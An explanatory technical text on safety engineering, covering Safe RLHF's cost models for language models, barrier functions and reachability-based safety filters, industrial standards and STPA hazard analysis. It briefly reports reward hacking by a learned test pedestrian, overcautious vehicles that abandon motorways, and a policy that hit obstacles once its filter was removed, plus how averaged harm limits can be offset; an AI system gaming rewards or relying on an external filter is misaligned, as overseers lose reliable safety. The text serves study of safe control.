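One open problem in OpenAI's 2019 post was how to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human preferences about costs. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this for a language model. The Peking University team believed it was the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. In ordinary RLHF, a single reward model has to represent everything people want from an answer. But a complete answer to a question about how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal and also more harmful, so an annotator choosing between them has to weigh helpfulness against harm.

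Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for each quality. Separating the judgements raised agreement between annotators from 62 per cent, when they gave a single overall preference, to 69 per cent on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, though they still disagreed about safety in a third of cases.

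The team trained a reward model R on the helpfulness comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))), so a difference of 2 in the scores corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent. The team trained a cost model C in the same way on the harmlessness comparisons, with higher scores for more harmful answers. A constraint depends on whether an answer is acceptable, but comparisons show only which of two answers is worse. The team therefore also used the safe and unsafe labels, training the cost model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

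Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a multiplier during training, as in the delivery example.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, and trained it in three rounds. In the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. The share of answers that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human raters found the final model more helpful than the original. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Middle weights did better but still did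 not match the adjustable multiplier when GPT-4 judged the answers. This agrees with what Achiam and colleagues found with their four-legged robot.

The reduction in harmful answers is large, but Dai and colleagues measured it on an evaluation set they built themselves, partly from the same searches for difficult prompts that supplied the training data. The method handled only single questions and answers, not longer conversations. They also recommend extra checks before and after the model produces an answer, so they did not consider the constraint sufficient.

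### What changed in the move

The algorithm hardly changed. *BeaverTails* (2023), a paper on the group's data, identifies it as PPO-Lagrangian, the combination that Ray and colleagues ran on simulated robots. In this case the method moved between the fields because the same people worked in both. Five of the eight people who wrote *Safe RLHF* also worked on Safety Gymnasium.

The main change was in how the cost is determined. In Safety Gym, the simulator detects whether the robot has touched a vase, so the cost is correct by definition. In Safe RLHF, the cost is a learned model's estimate of human judgement. A cost model trained on balanced data from all three rounds classified about 86 per cent of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Meeting the constraint therefore shows only that the cost model gives the answers a low average score. Training may also favour harmful answers that the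 cost model misclassifies as safe. The team collected fresh judgements and trained a new cost model in each round, which should catch some of these answers.

Limiting the average is also less strict for language models than for robots. A robot's collision cost is never negative, so a careful trip cannot cancel out a crash. The language model's cost model gives safe answers negative scores, so they can offset harmful ones. If the limit is zero, nine answers with a score of −1 and one very harmful answer with a score of 8 average −0.1 and satisfy the constraint. Dai and colleagues could set a lower limit, but the same kind of cancellation would still be possible.

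Violations during training matter much less for language models than for robots. A robot can hit someone while it is learning, but a harmful answer in a training run usually reaches only the annotators. Much of the work on CPO and shielding aimed to prevent such violations. A text-only model does not have this problem, though it would return if a model acted on real systems while learning.

Language models also have some users who deliberately look for failures, whereas people in a corridor do not usually try to make a robot run into them. The limit on harmful answers applies to the average over the training prompts, but the public chooses the prompts once the model is in use, and someone who finds a prompt that produces harmful answers can send it a thousand times.

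### Successors to Safe RLHF

Researchers have since changed almost every part of the method, and some have taken it back to robots that run on foundation models. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) was an early variant. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. It updates its multiplier by the rule λ_new = λ_old · exp(α · λ_old · J_C), where J_C is positive if the model is over its limit. This keeps λ above zero, but a small multiplier changes slowly. If αJ_C is 0.05, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by 5 per cent and a multiplier of 10 by 65 per cent.

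Other versions drop the adjustable multiplier or reinforcement learning itself. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which can work if it applies only to cost above the limit. In the delivery example, any penalty above 10 for each collision over the limit would make the quarter mixture the best policy, but a penalty on every collision would not. SafeDPO (2025) treats the constrained problem as supervised learning, which is usually simpler to run. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes LARA, which leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model produces its answer. The paper also describes SafeDPO and several other successors.

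Two successors address the weakness of averages. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make it harder for many safe answers to offset a very harmful one. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. This brings the language model work closer to the probabilistic guarantees that Brunke and colleagues placed in the middle of their scale for robots. But engineers can check the dynamics model behind a robot's guarantee against measurements of the robot, while the cost model behind HC-RLHF's guarantee can be checked only against annotators' opinions. In Dai and colleagues' data, annotators disagreed about safety a third of the time.

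## Barrier functions and reachable sets

A cap on the average number of collisions still allows collisions. Control engineers usually want to prove something stronger, that a machine starting in a safe state never reaches a failed one. Two of their main tools for this are control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Both need a model of the machine's dynamics, and engineers can use either to build a safety filter that checks each action before the machine carries it out.

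### Failed states and doomed states

Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s². Stopping from speed v with maximum braking a takes v²/(2a) metres, which here is 2 m. If the wall is only 1.5 m away, the robot can no longer avoid hitting it. Even at full braking, it reaches the wall one second later, still moving at 1 m/s.

The failure set contains only collisions, so the robot at 1.5 m is not in it. An action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Engineers therefore work with the safe set, the states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. In states outside both sets, failure has not happened yet but is unavoidable. At speed v, this robot is in the safe set if its distance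 to the wall is at least v²/(2a).

States from which failure is unavoidable can take up a large part of the permitted range. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a 2 kg pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The pendulum may lean up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) to either side. The motor can apply at most 3 newton-metres of torque, which is enough to hold the pendulum still only up to a lean of about 0.15 radians. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians is therefore within the limits, but the motor can't stop it from falling past them.

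### The barrier condition

A region of states is forward invariant under a policy if every path that starts in the region stays there. If the region also contains no failed states, a robot that starts there never fails. Engineers can check forward invariance one state at a time with Nagumo's condition, which requires only that h, a function that is positive inside the region, does not decrease at the edge. But the condition requires nothing in the interior, so a robot could satisfy it by driving at full speed up to the edge and then braking as hard as possible.

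A control barrier function spreads the braking out. The condition is

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far inside the region h is large and may fall quickly, near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h is never less than h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it, so a robot that starts inside the region stays there.

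For the delivery robot, a good choice is h = D − v²/(2a), where D is the distance to the wall. This is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. At 2.5 m and 2 m/s, h is 0.5 m. If the robot brakes at a rate b, the distance shrinks by v per second and the stopping distance shrinks by vb/a per second, so

ḣ = −v + vb/a = −2 + 2b.

With α = 1 per second, the condition is −2 + 2b ≥ −0.5, so the robot must brake at 0.75 m/s² or more. The same calculation gives the minimum braking at other distances, for a robot that is still moving at 2 m/s:

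| Distance to wall | h | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.75 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 2.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.875 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |

A small α makes the robot slow down early and gently, while a large α lets it brake late. The required braking never exceeds the 1 m/s² that the brakes can supply. In every state of the region, at least one available action therefore satisfies the condition, which makes h a control barrier function.

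Using distance alone, h = D, would not work because its rate of change is −v, which braking does not affect immediately. With α = 1, the robot would satisfy the condition at 2.5 m and break it at 1.9 m, whatever action it took. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) states the general rule that the action must appear in the first derivative of h. Engineers can meet this requirement by including speed in h, as here, or use an extended version of the condition that involves higher derivatives.

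### Finding the smallest correction

The robot already has a policy for making deliveries, and the filter should change its actions as little as possible. At each control step the filter therefore solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where x is the state, u_task is the action that the delivery policy proposes, and u must be within the machine's physical limits. If the brake is the only control, the answer is simple. In the 2.5 m case, the filter raises a proposed braking of 0.2 m/s² to 0.75 and leaves a proposed 0.9 unchanged.

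If the robot can also steer, the filter can combine braking and steering. Suppose each unit of steering s raises ḣ by 1, so the condition becomes 2b + s ≥ 1.5. If the policy proposes neither braking nor steering, the closest action that satisfies the condition is b = 0.6 and s = 0.3. The robot brakes a little less than before and swerves slightly.

Mathematicians call this a quadratic programme because it minimises a squared distance within limits that are straight lines (or flat surfaces, with more controls). The limits are straight because, in many machines, the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Computers can solve such problems quickly enough to solve one at every control step. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Wabersich and colleagues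 report that other teams have used barrier functions on walking robots, a robot arm in an industrial kitchen, and a racing drone flying at 100 km/h.

The smallest correction can keep the robot from reaching its goal. If the goal is directly behind a pillar, the smallest change may be to slow down rather than turn, and the robot may end up stopped in front of the pillar. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses unwanted resting points of this kind and cycles that a filtered robot can repeat for ever.

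Finding h is the harder problem. For the braking robot, h follows from school physics, but for a complex machine with limited motors there is no established general method, and Wabersich and colleagues call this an open research question.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set directly, so nobody has to guess a suitable h. It starts with a margin function g(x), which is negative in the failure set and positive outside it. For the delivery robot, g is the distance to the wall. The value function V(x) is then the best achievable worst margin:

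V(x) = max over policies of (min over time of g).

Each policy's score is its smallest margin from failure, and V is the highest of these scores. From 2.5 m, the robot can at best brake fully and stop 0.5 m from the wall, so V is 0.5. From 1.5 m, V is −0.5 because the robot would need another 0.5 m to stop. The safe set consists of all states where V is zero or more.

This approach goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who worked with Richard Bellman at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) explains that Isaacs showed how to turn a game with a yes-or-no result, such as whether a pursuer catches an evader, into a game over how close the pursuer gets. The best strategies for the second game are also best for the first.

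The value function satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next one:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

where f(x, u) is the state that follows from action u. The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst margin after the best next action, whichever is smaller. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation adds the present reward to the value of the next state, so later rewards can make up for a crash. Here the minimum replaces the sum, and nothing that happens later can cancel a failure.

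To solve the equation, a program starts with V = g everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass accounts for one more time step. With steps of one second, the value of the state at 1.5 m is 1.5 at the start, 0 after one pass and −0.5 after two, and then stays the same because the robot has stopped. The value at 2.5 m goes from 2.5 to 1 and then settles at 0.5.

The full version also has an opponent, d, which stands for everything the robot does not control, such as wind, worn motors or errors in the model:

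V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The engineer sets bounds on d, and the equation uses the worst case within them. For example, if a wet floor could reduce the robot's braking to 0.8 m/s², it would need 2.5 m to stop from 2 m/s, and at that distance it would be on the edge of the safe set.

In the dry-floor example, V and h are the same function. More generally, Hsu and colleagues note that V is a valid control barrier function whenever it is smooth enough. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two methods. But a barrier function designed by hand usually covers only part of the safe set.

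Wabersich and colleagues compared the methods on their pendulum, using six seconds of commands that switched between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other. The reachability filter had a notably larger safe region and changed the commands less, but its corrections sometimes jumped back and forth, while the barrier function filter's corrections were smooth. Both did much worse than a hypothetical filter that knew every future command, which overrode the commands for the first 1.8 seconds and then did not need to intervene again.

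### Why grids fail beyond a few dimensions

Programs usually calculate V on a grid of points covering the possible states. The pendulum has two state variables, its angle and angular velocity. Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points, about 20,000 in all, and the calculation took roughly a minute on a laptop.

With 100 points per variable, each additional variable multiplies the number of points by 100. A system with six variables needs a trillion points, which would take the same laptop more than 90 years if each point took as long as before. A basic model of a drone has twelve variables (its position, its orientation and the rate of change of each) and would need a trillion times as many points as the six-variable system. Engineers call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of the method at about six continuous variables.

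Engineers can design the safety filter for a simplified model of the robot and have the real robot follow that model's motion. Compton, Cohen and Ames (2025), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, warn that differences between the simplified and full models can cause safety violations. They simulate the full model ahead of time and use the result to tighten the barrier condition.

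Another way is to train a neural network to approximate V. The training program samples states, compares the two sides of the Bellman equation and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Researchers often use a discounted form of the equation,

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

because it has only one solution. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, recommend learned methods when the state has many dimensions. They suggest reinforcement learning if engineers can run the system but cannot write down its equations.

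The network makes larger problems tractable, but the proof no longer holds. Invariance requires the condition to be true at every point on the edge of the region, but training only makes the errors small at the sampled states. Suppose the delivery robot is 1.9 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. The true value is −0.1, but a network with a small error might return 0.05, and the filter would then treat the state as safe even though the robot can no longer avoid hitting the wall. Hsu and colleagues say that such filters are useful in practice but come with no guarantees.

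Engineers can recover some assurance by requiring V to exceed a small positive number, as Wabersich and colleagues did to allow for errors in their grid. They can also obtain a statistical guarantee if the robot's operating conditions are drawn from the same distribution as its training environments. More strictly, they can use the network only to propose an emergency manoeuvre, then simulate that manoeuvre under every disturbance within the bounds before relying on it. This restores the proof but makes the robot more cautious.

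### How a safety filter works

Hsu and colleagues show that barrier functions, reachability and several other methods lead to filters with the same three parts. A fallback policy can keep the robot safe. A monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. An intervention rule determines what the robot does when an action fails the check, such as switching to the fallback or taking the closest acceptable action.

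In the simplest filter for the delivery robot, the fallback is full braking and the monitor runs ten times a second. When the robot is 2.3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, continuing for a tenth of a second would bring it to 2.1 m. It could still stop from there, so the filter lets it continue. At 2.1 m, continuing for another tenth of a second would bring it to 1.9 m, too close to stop in time, so the filter switches to full braking and the robot stops 0.1 m from the wall.

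Hsu and colleagues prove that a filter built this way keeps the robot safe under any task policy, as long as the fallback works at the start. The filter allows an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. If the next action fails this check, the robot can use the fallback, which the previous check confirmed would work.

The task policy can therefore be a human driver or a neural network that nobody understands, and engineers can design the filter without knowing the task. Constrained reinforcement learning, however, normally needs new training for each new task. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) recommends filters for learned controllers because learning methods often cannot provide formal guarantees themselves.

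A rule that switches at the last moment gives the task policy the most freedom, but the robot may jerk if the policy keeps pushing it towards the edge of the safe set. A barrier function filter intervenes earlier and more gradually. Princeton University reports on its AI blog that people driving with a gradual filter had a smoother ride and were more satisfied than those with a switching filter.

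Some filters simulate the fallback at each step instead of calculating V or h. They check that it brings the robot to a state already known to be safe, such as a standstill in free space. Hsu and colleagues apply this to a robot in an unmapped building. The robot moves only if it could stop within the space it has already seen to be free. The method works for complex machines, but a poor fallback makes the filter intervene too often.

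Excessive caution is a problem for all filters. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that left a moderately busy motorway by the next exit because they could not find a safe gap to merge into.

### A robot that learned behind a filter

A filter can also protect a robot while it learns, but the robot may then learn to depend on it. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal in an arena 1.5 m square without hitting an obstacle, then tested the learned policies on a real four-wheeled robot. During training, the robot earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for a collision, which did not end the episode. They compared four training methods, each with 5 million steps and ten random seeds.

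The robot learned to reach the goal when a barrier function filtered its actions, and its reward peaked after about a million steps. Without the filter, it collected so many penalties that it never learned. But when the filter was switched off after training with it, the robot drove through the obstacle, both in simulation and in the real arena. Its value estimates were high even inside the obstacle, probably because the filter had prevented the collisions that would have lowered those estimates.

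In another version, the robot lost points whenever its action differed from the filter's, but the filter did not override it. That robot learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. The most successful version blended the filter's action with the robot's own and gradually reduced the filter's share to zero. By the end of training, the robot reached the goal and avoided the obstacle without the filter. But the guarantee weakens as the filter's share shrinks, so this kind of training is better suited to a simulator.

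The task was easy, with a single obstacle in a known position. The robot moved at 0.2 m/s, and cameras around the real arena tracked its location. Even so, the experiment shows that good behaviour with a filter in place is not evidence that the underlying policy is safe.

### What the guarantees assume

Hsu and colleagues reject the idea that a safety guarantee promises absolute safety. It covers a stated kind of failure under stated operating conditions.

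The engineer needs a model of the dynamics and a bound on its error. A filter designed for the worst case still works if the real error is within that bound. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a filter designed without accounting for disturbances may keep the robot only within a somewhat larger region. Suppose unmodelled effects can lower ḣ by up to 0.1 m/s. With α = 1 and spare braking power, h can fall no lower than −0.1 m, so an extra 10 cm of margin would be enough.

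The robot must also measure its state accurately. A robot whose sensor reads 2.3 m when the wall is 1.9 m away can apply the rule correctly and still crash. Some methods deal with this by checking every state consistent with the measurements, but they are more cautious and harder to compute. The assumption that the robot can measure its state is also difficult to meet for filters that use the learned representations of generative models, as Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) note in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*.

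The filter needs enough control authority, meaning motors and brakes strong enough to do what it requires. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which safety and actuator limits conflict and the quadratic programme has no solution. Adding a second safety rule could also leave the programme without a solution. If the delivery robot may not brake harder than 0.6 m/s² because its parcels would slide off, it cannot also brake at the 0.75 m/s² required at 2.5 m. The engineer has to include both limits when designing h, so that the robot starts to slow down earlier.

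Finally, someone has to specify the failure set. That is fairly easy when the failure is hitting a wall, but much harder in the proposals to prove general agents safe, because such agents can cause many more kinds of harm. Even the delivery robot could park across a fire exit, and its filter would not intervene unless an engineer had listed blocked exits as failures.

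## Safety in factories, infrastructure and shared human-robot workspaces

In chemical plants, railways and factories, engineers decide what counts as a failure through a hazard analysis. They list the events that could hurt people, estimate how often each would happen, and add protection until the rates are tolerable. They also plan for equipment faults and staff mistakes, which the proofs behind barrier functions usually leave out.

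### Integrity levels and accident rates

The main international standard for this work is IEC 61508, which covers safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. IEC (2022), an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A sensor that stops a machine provides functional safety, but a fixed railing does not because it doesn't respond to inputs.

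Engineers describe each safety function by what it has to do and how reliably it has to do it. In IEC's example, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The required reliability is a safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives these bands:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in accident rate |
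|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose that, without protection, the pressure in a vessel would rise far enough to kill someone about once every 10 years. A relief system that fails once in 80 demands (SIL 1) would reduce this to one death in 800 years. If the company wants no more than one in 10,000 years, it needs more protection, such as an alarm and an operator trained to shut the plant down. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator fails to act correctly one time in ten, so the two layers together would reduce the rate to one death in 8,000 years, which is still too high. Replacing the relief system with one that fails once in 150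 demands (SIL 2) would reduce it to one in 15,000 years.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) calls independence the most important rule of this method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA). It also warns against counting only the main device's failures. In studies that several companies shared, pressure relief valves failed in 0.1 to 2 per cent of cases, but workers had left a shut-off valve on the same pipe closed in about 1 to 4 per cent of cases, even though it was tagged as sealed open. The committee behind an industry guidebook therefore told plants to assume that the relief valve and shut-off valve together fail one time in ten, until they prove a lower error rate or install something more reliable.

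Duplicating a part helps less than it seems to, because one cause can make both copies fail. The 61508 Association works through a system with two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. It assumes that a tenth of failures have a cause that affects both valves, such as the same maintenance error, and the pair then fails in about one demand in 950. With the same formula and failure rates, one valve alone would fail in about one demand in 105, and two valves with no shared causes of failure would both fail in about one in 8,000.

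### Learned controllers with simple backups

A data centre operator might want a neural network to control the cooling because this would use less electricity than fixed settings. But nobody can calculate the probability that the network will turn the pumps down too far. IEC 61508 sets stricter requirements for parts whose behaviour is hard to define, so certifying the network itself would be difficult.

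Under HSE's guidance, the engineers can avoid this by limiting how reliable they claim the network is. A controller becomes safety-related if the plant's safety case relies on it failing dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If they claim nothing better than that, the network can remain an ordinary controller while separate equipment provides the protection. For example, a temperature sensor could trigger a relay that runs the pumps at full speed above 32°C, whatever the network commands. Engineers can test the relay and calculate how often it will fail. Protective relays in a power grid have a similar role, disconnecting a line when the current gets too high, regardless of which program is managing the power.

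The plant's safety still depends partly on the network. If the relay fails once in every 80 demands, and the network causes it to be needed once a year instead of once every 10 years, an accident will happen on average every 80 years instead of every 800. Training that rewards low energy use may make demands more frequent by pushing the temperature towards the limit. HSE therefore tells designers to account for failures in the ordinary controller that would put more demands on the protection.

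A backup also slows production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a factory study, describes a safety layer that places an imaginary sphere around each link of a robot and stops the robot when a person enters one. The layer recalculates the spheres every tenth of a second, making them larger when the robot moves faster. Total production time was 11 per cent longer than with no interventions, though a conventional method that slowed the robot according to its distance from people added more time. The comparison measures lost time, not how many injuries the layer would prevent.

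In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) looked for gaps in the backup safety system of a simulated mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory. The robot's main controller predicts where people will walk, and a laser scanner overrides it and stops the robot if anything comes too close. The main controller was not learned, but a backup can override a learned controller in the same way. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a simulated pedestrian to get hit by the robot. They ran 81 tests of up to 20,000 attempts each, varying the starting positions and the scanner's range, and compared two versions of the training with a pedestrian who moved at random.

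The more successful version caused more collisions than the random pedestrian in 24 of 27 configurations. In one case, the pedestrian had learned to approach through a gap between the areas the scanner covered. These collisions show that the backup had a flaw, but they do not give an accident rate, because real workers do not try to get hit. The other version caused more collisions than the random pedestrian in only 19 configurations. It added up a risk score at every moment, so the pedestrian could earn reward just by staying near the moving robot. Huck and colleagues call this reward hacking, the term alignment researchers use.

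Some machines have no simple safe state that a backup can put them in. A humanoid robot has to keep its balance while it stops, so its stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes using established safety components for the sensors and the stop signal but does not claim certification for the robot's reaction to that signal. A person can keep walking toward the robot while it stops, so at the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, each extra second of stopping time means placing the sensor 1.6 m farther from the robot.

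### How far a robot must stay from a person

The usual way to protect people near a moving robot arm is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. The formula in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z,

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the robot's stopping time and B is its braking distance. C allows for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and Z for errors in measuring both positions.

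Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 m/s towards a worker who is walking at 1.6 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops 0.3 seconds later. In those 0.4 seconds the worker covers 0.64 m. The arm travels 0.1 m before it starts to brake and 0.15 m while braking. With 0.12 m for C and Z, the separation distance is 1.01 m. If the arm brakes at the same rate from lower speeds, the worker can come closer:

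| Robot speed | Worker's movement | Robot's movement | C and Z | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.12 m | 1.01 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.12 m | 0.61 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.12 m | 0.43 m |

The worker's movement makes up most of the distance, so the result depends heavily on how fast the engineer assumes people move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum of 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. This assumption would shorten the distance at the top robot speed by 0.32 m, but a worker who lunges for a dropped part could move faster than 0.8 m/s.

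The reaction time has to be the worst case, as *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out. If a neural network usually detects the worker within 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.4, the engineer must use 0.4, which adds 0.78 m to the distance.

The simplest installations use a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone interrupts a beam. Others slow the robot before stopping it. The work cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) have a laser scanner with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed when the warning field is clear, runs at half speed when someone is halfway through it, and stops when they enter the protective field. If sensors track the person continuously, engineers can also apply reachability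 analysis to the person and the robot. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), this can let a robot keep working with someone about 0.2 m away.

### When robots may touch people

A robot that hands over a tool has to come within reach, so separation monitoring would stop it from doing its job. Engineers instead use power and force limiting, which allows contact but limits the energy of the contact. They treat the body part that the robot might hit as a spring of stiffness k. Compressing it to the maximum permitted force F takes F²/(2k) joules. For a limit of 140 newtons and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, this is 0.39 joules. If the body part has an effective mass of 40 kg and the robot has one of 5 kg, the robot may move at up to 0.42 m/s. A robot with an effective mass of 20 kg would have to stay below 0.24 m/s.

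*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) puts learned policies behind a safety filter that supports both methods and falls back on a verified stopping manoeuvre. For handovers, the filter slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before contact. The demonstration was entirely in simulation, and the filter received people's positions and speeds directly from the simulator, whereas a real robot cell would have to measure them.

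The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, now covers both methods in detail. Its 2011 edition listed four ways for people and robots to work together but did not explain how to implement them. ISO/TS 15066 added the details in 2016, and Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 fully incorporates it. The new edition includes force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. Companies that install robots designed for contact must also measure the forces and pressures in the finished application. The 2016 document is still sold with the new standards in ANSI's *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* package.

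### Trust, surprise and misread intent

A robot can keep to all of these limits and still frighten people. The survey by Lasota, Fong and Shah treats psychological safety as part of the subject, and fright can lead to physical injury. If the delivery robot brakes sharply half a metre from a visitor with a walking stick, it has met its constraint, but the visitor may step back and fall. People also act on their guesses about a robot's next move. If the robot swings left to get around a bin, someone may assume it is turning into an office and step into its path.

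Too much trust can be dangerous as well. A worker who has seen a robot stop a hundred times may no longer look before walking in front of it. The sensor has to work each time, so too much trust, like a careless controller, makes safety depend on the sensor more often. Workers annoyed by the stops may try to disable the sensor. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard has guidance on preventing this at stations where people load and unload machines by hand.

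Simulated tests can easily miss such problems. The people in Thumm and colleagues' simulation replay recorded movements. They can wait for a handover, but the robot cannot startle them. Huck and colleagues did not count collisions in which the person walked into a stationary robot, because they did not consider these the robot's fault. This rule is reasonable for testing a controller, but it would also exclude a collision with a robot that stopped abruptly in front of someone who had no time to react.

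### Accidents with no broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers, and that making each part more reliable does not ensure safety. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The gap in the laser scanner's coverage is an example, since neither the scanner nor the controller was faulty.

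A British study of 34 incidents involving control systems supports her emphasis on design. According to the IEC, the study traced 44 per cent mainly to the specification and another 21 per cent to design, installation or commissioning. The sample is small, but it suggests that plant engineers would recognise alignment researchers' concern about wrong specifications. The probabilities behind integrity levels would not reveal these errors, because a reliable relay can still have the wrong temperature limit.

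Leveson's method of hazard analysis, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts with the losses that people want to prevent. The analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, each with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. A controller can be a person, a program or a company. For each command, they then ask when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or ending it too soon would be dangerous. The delivery robot's stop command could cause harm in all four ways:

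- The robot stops in a fire door during an evacuation.
- It does not stop when someone is in front of it.
- It stops too late to avoid them.
- It stops but sets off again before they have passed.

The analysts look for the causes of each case, including causes outside the robot. Perhaps nobody connected the robot to the fire alarm because the building manager and the robot's supplier each expected the other to do it. A reliability calculation would show nothing wrong with the brakes, and a safety filter whose fallback is to stop would make the robot block the door. The remedy is a new requirement, for instance that the robot must clear any doorway before stopping for an alarm.

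### Open-ended uses and unknown hazards

A common objection to applying these methods to general AI systems is that the methods require a limited use and known hazards. ISO 10218 is limited in this way. ISO (2025) says that the part on robot installations covers intended use and misuse that the installer could reasonably foresee. It excludes service robots and any place open to the public, so it would not cover even the office delivery robot. Estimating failure probabilities also requires records of similar equipment. A general assistant that writes software and makes purchases has no complete list of uses, and a new version may replace it before anyone has collected a useful record.

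Systems engineers reply that limiting how a machine is used is one of their main safety measures. If nobody can say what a machine will be used for, they would conclude that it is not ready for use. They can also start an analysis without a list of faults, because STPA begins with losses and commands. For a software agent, the loss might be a payment to the wrong account, and the analysts would ask which commands could cause it and who could stop them. Engineers also expect to miss some hazards, so they add independent layers of protection and investigate near misses. Industry does not always do this well. Bridges and colleagues say that plants should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident with losses, but the actual number is about two.

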